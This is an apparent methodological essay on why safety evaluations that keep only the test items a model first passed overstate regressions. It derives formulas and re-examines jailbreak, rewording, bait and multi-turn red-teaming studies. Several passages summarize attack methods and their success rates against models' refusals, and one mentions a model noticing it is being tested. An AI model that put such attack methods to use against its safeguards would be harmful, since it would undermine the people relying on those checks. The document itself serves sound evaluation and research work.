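# Measuring safety regressions on test items a model first passed

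## What a safety regression is and why filtering on earlier passes misleads

A safety regression is a real drop in how reliably an AI model handles the same test cases safely when conditions change. The new condition may be an updated version of the model, a reworded prompt, an attack meant to break down the model's refusals, or a conversation with many turns instead of one. Some developers and outside evaluators run the tests once, keep only the cases the model passed, change the condition, and count how many of the kept cases now fail. That count tends to be too high because language models and the systems that grade them give somewhat different results from run to run, so some of the kept cases would have failed on a second try even if nothing had changed.

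AI companies publish comparisons of old and new models in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) compared an updated model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the model it was replacing in ChatGPT. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of the model's messages that complied with OpenAI's policies fell from 0.967 to 0.901. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression, but its online experiments showed no matching rise in bad responses, and it said it would investigate the disparity. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a decline on hateful requests that combine text and images, which the company judged not statistically significant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in multi-turn tests the model improved on its predecessor in conversations about biological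 weapons but regressed on surveillance and influence operations.

In each case, someone had to decide whether a lower number meant a less safe model, which is hard even with a complete set of tests.

### The parts of a safety test

An *item* is one test case, usually a prompt or a conversation, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. A *pass* is a response graded safe, such as a refusal to give those instructions. A response can also pass without being a refusal. OpenAI's August metric, "not_unsafe", accepts any output that OpenAI's policies do not disallow. The *judge* is the person, program or language model that does the grading. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge to sort the responses of four small open models into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. A *baseline run* is a run under the original condition, such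 as giving every prompt once to the current model before it is updated.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Stochastic decoding* means generating text by drawing randomly from those probabilities, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a set of instructions on another. A setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the most likely token, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely one. The *pass probability* is the chance that a given model passes a given item on one fresh run under fixed conditions. If a model would refuse a prompt in 90% of runs over the long term, its pass probability on that prompt is 0.9, although any single run shows only a pass or a fail.

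Larsen put 876 harmful prompts to each of the four models 20 times, using four temperatures and five random seeds (a seed fixes the sequence of random draws). Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the prompts received more than one label over the 20 runs. Part of this variation was between refusals and partial answers. When Larsen counted partial answers as safe, reducing the three labels to pass or fail, the average share of prompts with inconsistent labels fell from 24.9 to 11.4 percent.

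Lowering the temperature reduces the variation in labels but does not eliminate it. At temperature 0, the labels on 5 to 12 percent of prompts still varied across the five seeds, probably because graphics processors round their arithmetic slightly differently from one batch to the next. The judge also adds some noise. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave five byte-identical responses to each of 154 prompts, and the judge still graded nine of those prompts inconsistently.

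These models had 7 to 12 billion parameters and were given plain harmful requests with no attack added, so the percentages may not carry over to the much larger models that companies deploy. But results for larger models vary too. OpenAI warns in both of its system cards that its evaluations are "subject to some variation".

### Why evaluators keep only the passes

Some published tests drop items the model has already failed, for reasons that seem sensible. If the model has already given out bomb instructions, its grade on that item cannot get any worse, so the item seems useless for detecting a decline. Generating and grading each response also costs money, and the cost rises quickly when the new condition is a long conversation or an attack that makes many attempts. Finally, if a plain request already obtained the harmful response, counting that item as a success would overstate what the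 attack achieved.

Filtering on earlier passes treats the grade from one run as if it were a fixed property of the item. The filter can exclude an item with a pass probability of 0.7, which has plenty of room to fall, because the model happened to fail it once. It can also keep an item with a pass probability of 0.5 that the model passed by luck and is as likely as not to fail on the next run.

If you toss 100 fair coins and keep only the ones that land heads, you will have about 50. If you toss those again, about 25 will land tails. About half the kept coins will appear to have got worse, and their rate of heads will have fallen from 100 percent to about 50 percent, even though no coin has changed. If you also toss the discarded coins again, about 25 of them will land heads, which brings the total back to about 50 in 100. The apparent decline comes entirely from leaving out the discarded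 coins.

A well-trained model refuses most plainly harmful requests nearly every time, so most safety items are not much like fair coins. A closer analogy is a collection of 100 coins in which 80 have heads on both sides and 20 are fair. The first toss gives about 90 heads. If we toss those 90 again, the 80 two-headed coins come up heads, but about five of the ten fair coins come up tails. That leaves about 85 heads out of 90, or 94 percent. The score appears to fall nearly six points from 100 percent, but only because the 90 coins were chosen for having come up heads.

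Six points is much less than 50 but not small for this field, since the self-harm decline that OpenAI judged significant was 6.6 points. (The older model scored below a perfect 1 in that run, so OpenAI had not kept only the items it passed.) The size of the false decline depends on how the pass probabilities are spread over the items, and it can be calculated with a short formula.

### Dr. X and the ten worst problems

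The computer scientist Paul Cohen warned AI researchers about this in *Regression Effects* (1995), a section of the textbook *Empirical Methods for Artificial Intelligence*. In his example, Dr. X runs a program on 100 test problems to get a baseline, then modifies the program to improve it. He wants a stringent test of the changes but does not want to run another 100 trials, so he tests the modified program only on the ten problems where the original did worst, with scores between 0 and 6. The scores go up, and Dr. X is delighted.

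Cohen suggests asking Dr. X, "Does chance play any role in determining scores?" If the answer is yes, Dr. X has made two related mistakes. First, he chose problems whose scores have, in Cohen's phrase, "nowhere to go but up", because a program that scored zero, the lowest possible score, can only match or beat that on the next attempt. Second, he overlooked the part chance plays in each score. Cohen treats a score as the sum of a true value, which belongs to the program and the problem, and a chance value, which is different on every run. The lowest scores in a batch are disproportionately those with bad luck, which does not carry over to the next run. We would therefore expect the original program to improve as well if it were rerun on the same ten problems.

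Dr. X selected problems the program had failed, and this error made the program look better. Cohen points out that selecting on success has the opposite effect. If the unmodified program is rerun on its ten highest-scoring problems, it will seem to get worse. A safety evaluator who keeps only the passed items makes this same selection. The effect is more extreme with pass-or-fail grades than in Cohen's example, because every kept item already has the top score and so can only stay the same or fall.

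Cohen writes that the best remedy is to run the same problems before and after the change. If there is money for only ten problems the second time, Dr. X should rank all 100 by their first scores and take every tenth, so that the sample has good and bad scores in their original proportions. The same method works for safety tests. If a model passed 90 items out of 100 and an evaluator can retest only ten, they should be nine of the passes and one of the failures, and the new pass rate should be compared with the original 90 percent, not with 100. This saves as much testing as Dr. X's method without its bias, although ten items will give a very rough answer. Cohen also cautions that when one sample has ten results and the other has 100, a barely significant difference between their averages should be treated with suspicion.

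Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. They use the term when things picked for an extreme measurement turn out less extreme when measured again. Francis Galton first noticed the pattern in the sizes of seeds. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), he reported that the adult children of unusually tall or short parents differed from the average height by only about two-thirds as much as their parents did. Software engineers use "regression" to mean a fault that an update introduces, and in a filtered safety test, regression to the mean can be mistaken for a safety regression of this kind.

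### The results that nobody collects

The statistician Stephen Senn emphasizes the missing data in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean* (2011), where he simulates the blood pressure of 1,000 people on two occasions with no treatment in between. The group's average is close to 90 both times. On the first occasion, 285 people have readings above 95, a common threshold for high blood pressure. A clinic would normally call back only those 285, and their second readings average more than 2 points lower, so they seem to have improved without treatment. Some of the other 715 people have risen above the threshold by the second occasion. Including them would correct this impression, but the clinic has not called them back. An evaluator who drops failed items makes the same omission in reverse, and never sees the items that the model failed the first time and would pass now.

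Those unseen improvements matter even when chance plays a modest part. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested two versions of a small open model, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, asking each question ten times. It graded correctness rather than safety, but the same arithmetic applies. The newer version did slightly better overall, with 38.6 percent correct against 37.0. Cacioli set aside the questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong, and sorted the rest by the older version's score. Of the 187 questions the older version had answered correctly at least eight times in ten, 105 got worse by more than measurement error could explain and none got better. Of the 454 it had answered correctly at most twice in ten, 163 got better and none got worse.

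An evaluator who kept only the older version's successes would therefore have reported a decline in a model that had improved overall. Luck doesn't explain all of this, since each question was run ten times. Some questions really did become harder for the new version, and others became easier. But a question that already scores near the top of the scale has little room to improve, so a set of such questions shows the losses and leaves out most of the gains.

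Comparing single runs adds further error. With one answer per version at temperature 0, 329 questions changed grade between the two. Cacioli found that 83 of them, about a quarter, showed no reliable change over the repeated runs.

When a kept item fails under the new condition, its first pass may have been luck. How often that happens depends on lasting differences between items, which can be large. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses got the same label. By that standard, 89 percent of the requests for copyrighted material were unstable, and none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were. A first pass was therefore good evidence about the next run for a self-harm prompt, but not for a request for song lyrics. Only what is left after allowing for luck and these differences can count as real change, meaning that the model's pass probability on the item has moved.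 One pass followed by one fail can't separate chance in the first run, lasting differences between items, and real change, so a sound measurement has to collect enough data to do so.

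## Why passed items score lower on the next run

The formula for the false decline uses only the model's average pass probability and how much that probability varies from item to item.

### Deriving the false decline

Every item in the full set has its own pass probability, p. The average of p over all the items is μ (mu), and the variance of p, its average squared distance from μ, is V. E[ ] means an average over the items, so E[p] = μ.

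The derivation assumes that runs on the same item are independent, so a lucky pass on the first run does not make another more likely. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use the same set-up for coding problems and point out that a provider could break the assumption by caching answers or changing the model it serves between runs.

An item passes the first run with probability p, so the expected share of items that pass is μ. It passes two runs in a row with probability p × p, so the expected share that pass both is E[p²]. Dividing the second share by the first gives the pass rate to expect on the second run among items that passed the first:

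retest rate = E[p²] / E[p]

By the definition of variance, E[p²] equals μ² + V, so the retest rate is μ + V/μ. This is at least μ, because items with a high pass probability are more likely to get through the filter, but it is below 100 percent unless the model passes every kept item every time. Every kept item passed the first run, so the starting rate was 100 percent and the false decline is 1 − μ − V/μ.

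A change of units makes this easier to read. For a given μ, the variance is largest when the model always passes some items and always fails the rest, and it then equals μ(1 − μ). Dividing the actual variance by this maximum gives the test–retest reliability, ρ (rho):

ρ = V / (μ(1 − μ))

This is the share of the variation in single-run results that comes from lasting differences between items and not from chance. It is 1 if the model gets the same grade on an item every time, and 0 if every item has the same pass probability. Putting V = ρμ(1 − μ) into the expression for the false decline gives

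false decline = (1 − μ)(1 − ρ)

A passed item scored 1, which is 1 − μ above the average. A share ρ of that gap comes from lasting properties of the items that passed, and the rest was luck, which does not carry over to the next run. For the earlier collection of 80 two-headed coins and 20 fair ones, μ is 0.9, V is 0.04 and ρ is 0.44, so the false decline is 0.1 × 0.56, or 5.6 points, matching the earlier result.

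The same relation holds for measurements on a continuous scale. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) considers the slope of a line relating each subject's change to its first score. If the true change does not depend on the starting value, the expected slope is R − 1, where R is the repeatability of the measurement. With pass-or-fail grades, the first score is 1 or 0, so the slope is the average change among the passes minus the average change among the failures. For an unchanged model, the passes fall by (1 − μ)(1 − ρ) on average and the failures rise by μ(1 − ρ), so the slope is ρ − 1.

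### The largest possible false decline

Since ρ cannot be negative, the false decline is at most 1 − μ. It reaches that limit when all the items have the same pass probability, so that a first pass carries no information about which items are easier. *Regression Effects* briefly assumes that all of Dr. X's problems are equally challenging to explain his mistake.

Auerbach, Eshleman and Trangucci (2018) give an example from road safety in *A Hierarchical Bayes Approach to Adjust for Selection Bias in Before-After Analyses*. In an imaginary city of 100 roads, each road has a 10 percent chance of a fatality in any year. Ten roads have one, and the city selects those ten for study but changes nothing. The next year, we would expect a fatality on only one of them. The rate on the selected roads falls from 100 percent to 10 percent, a drop of 90 percentage points, which is 1 − μ when μ is 0.1.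 The rate on the other 90 roads rises from zero to 10 percent.

An evaluator can apply the limit without knowing ρ. Suppose a model passed 90 percent of a full test set and then, under a new condition, failed 14 percent of the items it had passed. Chance can explain at most 10 of those 14 points, so at least 4 must reflect a real regression, allowing for sampling error in both figures. If the model had failed only 8 percent, chance could explain all the failures, and the evaluator would need repeated runs to estimate ρ. The evaluator cannot calculate the limit if a report gives results only for the kept items and omits the original pass rate.

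The false decline is often well below the limit. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems, at temperature 0.3, and had an automatic judge test the code. Their estimates give the decline to expect if someone kept only the problems a model solved in one run and ran the same model on them again. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Pass rate on all problems | ρ | False decline on passed problems |
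|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 0.66 | 4.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.59 | 7.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 0.78 | 9.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.1% | 0.65 | 16.1 points |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.95 | 3.2 points |

Qwen-Turbo solved far fewer problems than Gemini 3.1 Pro but had a smaller false decline, because it solved nearly the same ones from run to run. A high pass rate therefore doesn't guarantee a small false decline. These are coding results, and both μ and ρ could be quite different for refusals.

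### An example with 1,000 items

For example, a safety test might have 1,000 items, a μ of 0.9 and a ρ of 0.5. This ρ is a little lower than the values in the table. Zhou and colleagues estimated ρ at between 0.59 and 0.66 for the four models that solved more than 80 percent of the problems.

The variance is half of 0.09, or 0.045, so E[p²] is 0.81 + 0.045 = 0.855. If the evaluator runs all 1,000 items twice on the same model, these are the expected counts.

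| | Pass on second run | Fail on second run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed first run | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Failed first run | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Of the 900 items that passed, 45 now fail, so the score on the kept items drops from 100 percent to 95 percent. The formula gives the same drop, 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5 points. Of the 100 items that failed, 45 now pass. The two groups of 45 match because an item with pass probability p has the same probability, p(1 − p), of passing and then failing as of failing and then passing. An evaluator who keeps only the passed items sees only the top row of the table, which leaves out the 45 new passes.

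These are averages over many possible re-runs. In any one re-run, the number of new failures among the 900 could easily be 38 or 52.

Now suppose an update multiplies every item's pass probability by 0.95, so an item at 0.6 falls to 0.57. The kept items had an average pass probability of 0.95 before the update, so they now score 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 percent. The evaluator reports a drop of 9.75 points from the first run's 100 percent. The update caused 4.75 points of that drop, and the other 5 would have appeared without it.

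On the full set, however, the average pass probability falls from 90 percent to 85.5 percent, a drop of 4.5 points. The real decline among the kept items is slightly larger, at 4.75 points, because the update lowers each item's pass probability by a twentieth of its value and the kept items started at an average of 95 percent. Removing the false decline therefore gives the real decline for the kept items, which may differ from the decline for the whole test.

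Here the gap is only a quarter of a point, but other kinds of change can make it larger or reverse it. If d is the fall in an item's pass probability, the real drop on the kept items equals the average of d over the full set plus Cov(p, d)/μ. The covariance, Cov(p, d), is positive if the reliable items fall most and negative if the unreliable ones do. In the example of 80 two-headed coins and 20 fair coins, if the fair ones were bent so that they landed heads only a quarter of the time, the expected number of heads in the full collection would fall from 90 to 85, a drop of 5 points. Among the 90 coins that first landed heads, the real drop would be only 2.8 points, because just ten of them are fair and the filter has removed the other half of the coins that got worse. A safety update that weakens refusals mainly on borderline requests would produce the same pattern. The filtered set would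 understate the real decline, but it would also show an additional, apparent decline because some items first passed by luck.

### Requiring several passes

Keeping only items that the model passed several times in a row reduces the false decline, since a model is less likely to pass a doubtful item three times by luck than once. By the same reasoning as before, if k passes are required, the false decline is 1 − E[pᵏ⁺¹]/E[pᵏ]. The mean and variance of the pass probabilities no longer determine this quantity, so we need to know more about their distribution.

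A common choice is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and its ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). In the running example, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. About 62 percent of the items then have a pass probability above 0.99, and about 8 percent have a pass probability below 0.5.

Under this distribution, as Zhou and colleagues note, the chance of passing k runs in a row is a product of k fractions: a/(a + b), then (a + 1)/(a + b + 1), and so on. Adding one more run multiplies the product by (a + k)/(a + b + k). That last fraction is the retest rate for items that have already passed k times, so

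false decline after k passes in k runs = b / (a + b + k)

| Passes required | Items kept | Kept items that fail the next run | False decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 900 | 45 | 5 points |
| 3 of 3 | about 827 | about 21 | 2.5 points |
| 5 of 5 | about 790 | about 13 | 1.7 points |

The benefit of requiring more passes shrinks quickly. Reducing the false decline to one point would take nine passes in nine runs. The stricter filter also discards 110 more items than the single-pass filter, all of which the model had passed at least once. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) uses a beta model for a related bias in the image dataset ImageNet-v2. That bias also shrinks with more readings but doesn't disappear.

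The exact figures assume that pass probabilities follow a beta distribution. With the 80 two-headed coins and 20 fair ones, hardly any fair coins would remain after five heads in a row, and the false decline would fall from 5.6 points after one head to 0.4 after five. The decline shrinks more slowly under the beta distribution because many items have pass probabilities such as 0.9 or 0.95, so they can pass five runs and still fail the sixth. The formula for the decline after a single pass, (1 − μ)(1 − ρ), holds for any distribution.

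### Where the chance comes from

The formulas treat several sources of chance as a single quantity. The most familiar source is token sampling, which generally matters more at higher temperatures. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts that received more than one label across the five seeds rose from 5.1 percent at temperature 0 to 12.7 percent at 0.3 and 23.6 percent at 1.0. A value of ρ is therefore specific to a model and a temperature.

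Random grading errors by the judge also cause a false decline, because they lower the pass probability just as unsafe responses do. If a model refuses all of 1,000 harmful requests and the judge wrongly marks a random 2 percent of refusals as unsafe on each run, about 980 items pass the first time. About 2 percent of those fail on the next run, and the model seems to have become less safe although it has never given a harmful answer. Here ρ is 0, so the false decline is as large as it can be for that μ. Only errors that vary from run to run contribute to the false decline. If the judge made the same mistakes every time, those items would fail on every run and never enter the kept set.

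Judges' verdicts vary more when the decision is close. In Yagubyan (2026), *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI models compared 29 fixed pairs of answers 50 times each, with the order of the answers randomized. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict for that pair. The medians were only 4 and 6 percent, because verdicts on a few pairs were split almost evenly. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which makes this task harder than recognizing a plain refusal. For comparison, Larsen's safety judge gave different verdicts on fewer than 4 percent of pairs of identical responses.

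Switching judges between runs adds a consistent difference in strictness to this random error. Larsen had two judges grade the same 35,005 responses. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 30,453 of them refusals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 2,520 of those, or 8.3 percent, a different label. An evaluator who filtered with Llama and then graded the same responses with Haiku could report a decline of that size.

Prompt wording is the source of noise that evaluators can most easily miss. Suppose a model runs at temperature 0 on software that produces the same output every time, and the judge is equally consistent. For any one wording, the model either always passes or always fails. A re-run of the kept prompts shows no failures, ρ is 1, and the test appears noise-free.

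Deterministic decoding removes only the randomness between runs of the same prompt, so passed items can still fail if the evaluator rewords every prompt. For some requests, the model may refuse eight out of ten paraphrases, including the original wording. A new paraphrase then has about a one in five chance of failing, even if it is no more adversarial than the original. The formula still applies, but p is now the share of comparable wordings that the model passes, and ρ is how well results repeat from one wording to another. With a μ of 0.9 and a ρ of 0.5 across wordings, 45 of the 900 kept items would fail, as in the running example.

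This assumes that the original wording was typical of the pool. If the evaluator wrote the originals as blunt requests and the new versions as disguised ones, the disguise may have a real effect, and the measured drop will include both that effect and the false decline.

Small changes in wording can shift the scores of many items while barely changing the average. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports figures from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who added irrelevant context to benchmark questions. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the median absolute change in the average score was 0.0068 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median of the average absolute change per item was 0.0678, about ten times as large. Most of the gains and losses must therefore have cancelled out. That could not happen in a set of previously passed items, because their scores can only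 stay the same or fall.

Some studies build this kind of selection into a metric. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) puts the same questions to models in eight presentations and tracks "retention", the share of initially correct answers that stay correct in every presentation so far. If the eight presentations were equally difficult and a model had the beta-distributed pass probabilities of the running example, its accuracy would be 90 percent in every presentation, but its retention would fall to 84 percent by the eighth. A falling retention curve is therefore not evidence that the later presentations were harder. Retention is still a reasonable measure of consistency, and the study also reports accuracy for each presentation.

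### Strengths that belong to one model

So far the model has been the same on both runs, or has changed in the same way on every item. Comparing two different models raises another problem, which would remain even if scores did not vary by chance.

Suppose that models A and B are equally safe over the whole test, but A is especially reliable at refusing requests for phishing emails and B at refusing requests for fake invoices. If the evaluator keeps only the items that A passed, the set will contain too many requests for phishing emails and too few for fake invoices. B will score lower than A on this set because the evaluator has selected for A's lasting strengths as well as its luck.

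The calculation needs one more quantity: r, the correlation between the two models' pass probabilities across the items. If A and B have the same μ and the same V, then B's expected drop from 100 percent on the items that A passed is (1 − μ)(1 − rρ). This is the sum of two parts:

- (1 − μ)(1 − ρ), which comes from run-to-run chance
- (1 − μ)ρ(1 − r), which comes from lasting strengths that A has and B lacks

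In the running example with an r of 0.6, B scores 93 percent on the kept items, 7 points below A's first run. A fresh run of A would score 95 percent, so 5 of those points are due to chance. The other 2 are due to A's particular strengths, which are still there when A runs again. Comparing B with the fresh run therefore removes the 5 points but leaves the 2, which look like a safety regression even though B is just as safe overall.

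Requiring more passes from A increases the part of B's drop that comes from A's strengths, because a stricter filter excludes more of A's lucky passes and so is better at finding items that suit A. If B's average pass probability rises linearly with A's, then requiring A to pass five runs out of five makes B's total drop 5 points, with 1.7 from chance and 3.3 from A's strengths.

The effect occurs in image classifiers even without random variation between runs, since a trained network normally gives the same answer to the same image. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both classified 78.3 percent of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4 percent of the full set. Assuming that gains and losses were equal, Yan and colleagues estimated that 5.2 percent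 of the full set were "negative flips", images that the first network got right and the second got wrong. That is 6.6 percent of the images the first network got right, so an evaluator who kept only those images would report a decline of 6.6 points between two equally accurate networks.

To compare pairs of models with different error rates, Yan and colleagues divide the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. When the models are equally accurate, this ratio equals the factor 1 − rρ above. For two smaller networks that differed only in their training runs, the ratio was about 30 percent, so the networks shared most, but far from all, of their strengths and weaknesses.

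Language models show larger losses. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested successive versions of small open models at temperature 0. They divide negative flips by the old model's successes, not by all items, so their rates are not directly comparable with those of Yan and colleagues. Llama 3 answered 951 of 3,000 multiple-choice questions correctly, and Llama 3.1 got 277 of those wrong, or 29.1 percent. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, so Llama 3.1 must have correctly answered about 260 questions that Llama 3 had missed. Gemma 2 scored 14.2 points higher than Gemma 1.1 overall but failed 24.7 percent of the questions that Gemma 1.1 had answered correctly.

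Some of these losses probably reflect near-ties, where the older model only slightly preferred the passing answer, more than the loss of a lasting ability. At temperature 0, a model gives the same answer whether its preference is slight or overwhelming, but a small update can reverse a slight one. In the Llama comparison, the older model had been less confident on the lost question in about 84 percent of random pairs of one lost and one retained question. Sheng and Lu found a much weaker link between low confidence and later failure on coding problems. As with a pass that depends on lucky wording, re-running the same prompt does not expose a near-tie, but a paraphrase might.

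Repeated sampling gives better evidence that some strengths last. In Cacioli's ten-run comparison, Llama 3.1 declined in physics and improved in law, economics and psychology, while Qwen 3 declined in law and improved in the other three subjects. Among the Qwen questions that changed by more than measurement error, the median change was 0.9, or nine answers in ten. Differences this large and this concentrated by subject are hard to explain by luck in the first run.

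Filtering can also select items that expose one model's lasting weaknesses. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language datasets by removing the examples that simple classifiers built on one model's representations could easily predict. They then scored 18 models on the remaining examples. Most models did worse on the filtered sets, but the drop was disproportionately large for a model that shared its pretrained base with the one used for filtering. The scored models were trained separately from the filtering models, so bad luck in a single run cannot explain the extra drop. The weaknesses came from the shared base and were also present in a newly trained copy.

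## Recognising a selected item set and the direction of its bias

Evaluators rarely say they are using a selected item set, but a reader can usually tell from the method section. The quickest check is which items the denominator of the main failure rate includes. If it includes only "requests the model initially refused" or "questions answered correctly before the attack", the evaluator selected the items based on earlier results from one of the models.

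The reader should then check whether the evaluator also uses that earlier result as the baseline. An evaluator who keeps 900 passed items and measures the decline from 100 percent has used the first run both to choose the items and to set the baseline. If the unchanged model were run again on the 900 items, lucky passes in the first run would no longer inflate the baseline, but the items would still favour the model's lasting strengths.

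A developer may select items before anyone computes a rate, by building a test from cases that existing models got wrong and then scoring every new model on all of it. The denominator is then the whole test, so the evidence of selection is in the developer's description of how the items were collected, often in words such as "challenging" or "adversarial".

### A metric with selection built in

Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *StabilityBench*, measured how often models change their answers when a user adds a distracting or misleading message, which they call a bait. One bait proposes a wrong answer, and another simply asks "Are you sure?" after the model has replied. The main measure for these tests is the Bait Degradation Rate:

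Bait Degradation Rate = (items right alone and wrong with the bait) / (items right alone)

Kondrup and colleagues applied it to maths problems, health questions and 100 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests that a model should refuse. On StrongREJECT the rate reached 12.5 percent.

If the bait were a blank message with no effect on the model, the formula would compare two runs of the same model. Its expected value would be the false decline, (1 − μ)(1 − ρ), or 5 percent in the running example. The rate cannot be negative, because it excludes items the model got wrong without the bait and right with it.

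Kondrup and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0.7 and report averages over five seeds, but they do not explain how the five runs determine whether an item was "right alone", which affects the size of the bias. If they averaged the rates from each seed, the result would be steadier, but the bias would still be 5 points in the running example. If an item counted as right when at least three of five runs were right, both with and without the bait, the bias would be about 2.6 points under the beta distribution used earlier. If all five runs without the bait had to be right, and each baited run counted separately, it would be 1.7 points.

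The paper reports no comparison run without a bait, although its data could supply one. Each original item was run under five seeds, so the degradation rate without a bait is the share of items right under one seed that were wrong under another.

Kondrup and colleagues also report a Flip Rate, the share of all items whose grade changed in either direction, and treat its even higher values as further evidence of instability. The Flip Rate counts losses and gains equally, but it too is above zero for an unchanged model. In the running example, 45 of 1,000 items go from pass to fail and 45 go from fail to pass, so the Flip Rate is 9 percent, while the degradation rate is 5 percent. We should therefore expect chance alone to produce a Flip Rate above the degradation rate whenever a model passes more than half the items.

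Comparisons between baits are more reliable. Every bait is measured against the same original runs, so the false decline is the same for each and cancels out when one rate is subtracted from another. On StrongREJECT, only the two baits that contained a wrong answer or false information had rates above 10 percent, and selection does not explain why they did more damage than the others. A separate problem is that a judge model confirmed for only 35 percent of the StrongREJECT requests that the altered version kept the original task. Kondrup and colleagues attribute this partly to the judge refusing to process harmful text.

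### Studies that keep only refused requests

Since at least 2023, researchers who study jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's refusals) have selected test prompts that models initially refused. *Jailbroken* (2023) used GPT-4 to generate harmful prompts and kept 317 that neither GPT-4 nor Anthropic's Claude v1.3 would answer. The most effective single attack on each model then obtained harmful answers to 93 percent of them from GPT-4 and 89 percent from Claude. The paper reports a control using unaltered prompts only for a different set of 32, where GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3 percent and Claude to none.

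The omission hardly matters here, since a few points of false decline would not change a result near 90 percent. It matters much more when the headline figure is small. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) started with requests for things like ransomware notes and keylogger code, and kept each one only after checking by hand that the model refused it. This left 66 requests for GPT-4.1 and 65 for GPT-4o. Heverin does not state how many times the model had to refuse each request. Heverin then tried 25 rewordings of each request, and GPT-4.1 complied at least partly with 5.28 percent of them and GPT-4o with 4.37 percent.

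Heverin concludes that single-prompt tests overestimate safety. That may well be true, but Heverin did not rerun the original requests, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the rewording contributed. Readers also can't work out the largest possible false decline, because that requires knowing what share of candidate requests the model refused before filtering. Some rewordings were milder than the original requests, asking for a high-level or conceptual description.

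In Heverin's results, 31.8 percent of the requests to GPT-4.1 had at least one failure. But with 25 tries per request, a constant failure chance of only 1.5 percent on each try would produce about the same figure. The differences between types of request are more informative. Neither model ever complied with a reworded request for malware code, so luck in passing the filter can't have been important for those requests. GPT-4.1 did comply with 24 percent of the reworded requests for ransomware text. The models may have been close to complying with these even in the original wording, and only a re-run would show whether they were.

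A rate of about 5 percent can come from resampling alone. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) examined how often the model QwQ-32B remarks in its reasoning that it is being tested. In one analysis, the researchers kept only questions that had drawn no such remark. They did not apply this filter to the results of a control condition in which they altered randomly chosen neurons, and there the remarks reappeared in 5 to 9 percent of responses to the kept questions. The researchers attribute this to fresh random draws at temperature 0.6. The filter works the same way for remarks about testing as it does for harmful answers.

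The problem is smaller at temperature 0. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded harmful requests, used this setting and found that repeated runs disagreed on 1.0 to 4.3 percent of refusal verdicts, with the changes split about equally between the two directions. If the model refused 90 percent of requests on the first run and only those were kept, between 0.6 and 2.4 percent of them would fail on a second run.

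The bias can also distort a comparison between models when each model has its own filtered set. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked Qwen2.5 chat models of several sizes by adding a short string of optimized tokens to StrongREJECT requests. They scored each model only on the requests it had refused before the attack. They argued that otherwise a failure under attack might reflect a lack of capability rather than robustness. This reasoning suits the study's classification tasks better than refusals, since a model that answers a harmful request without any attack has already failed a safety test.

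Howe and colleagues found that the larger chat models were more robust. Before the attack, the smallest model refused 55.6 percent of the requests and the largest refused 98.1 percent. Chance could therefore account for up to 44.4 points of decline in the smallest model but no more than 1.9 points in the largest. The true figure for the smallest model could be far below that limit, but the bias makes larger models look more robust, so it may explain part of the finding. The study's 95 percent confidence intervals account for the limited number of requests but not for this bias. Howe and colleagues' definition of the metric does not include rerunning the kept requests without the attack.

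Selecting on refusal can make a model look safer if the evaluator never starts a new conversation. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), automated attackers succeeded in 54.7 percent of all five-turn conversations but in only 6.64 percent of those where the model's first reply was a refusal. The researchers attribute this to the refusal staying in the conversation and making later refusals more likely. But selecting these conversations also favours requests that the model reliably refuses, which would probably have a low success rate in a new conversation too. Repeating the same requests in new conversations would help separate the two explanations.

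### Filtering without reusing the result

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) selected questions by refusal but measured the baseline again after selection. The study tests a sales technique in which someone asks for something large, is refused, and then asks for something smaller. The main items are 60 opinion questions, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. Jordan kept a question if Claude Opus 5 refused it in at least one of four tries, then asked every question ten more times in new conversations. Opus 5 answered 29.3 percent of the time when asked directly and 65.8 percent of the time after first refusing a larger version of the question. Chance results in the four screening tries cannot explain this difference, because neither figure includes them.

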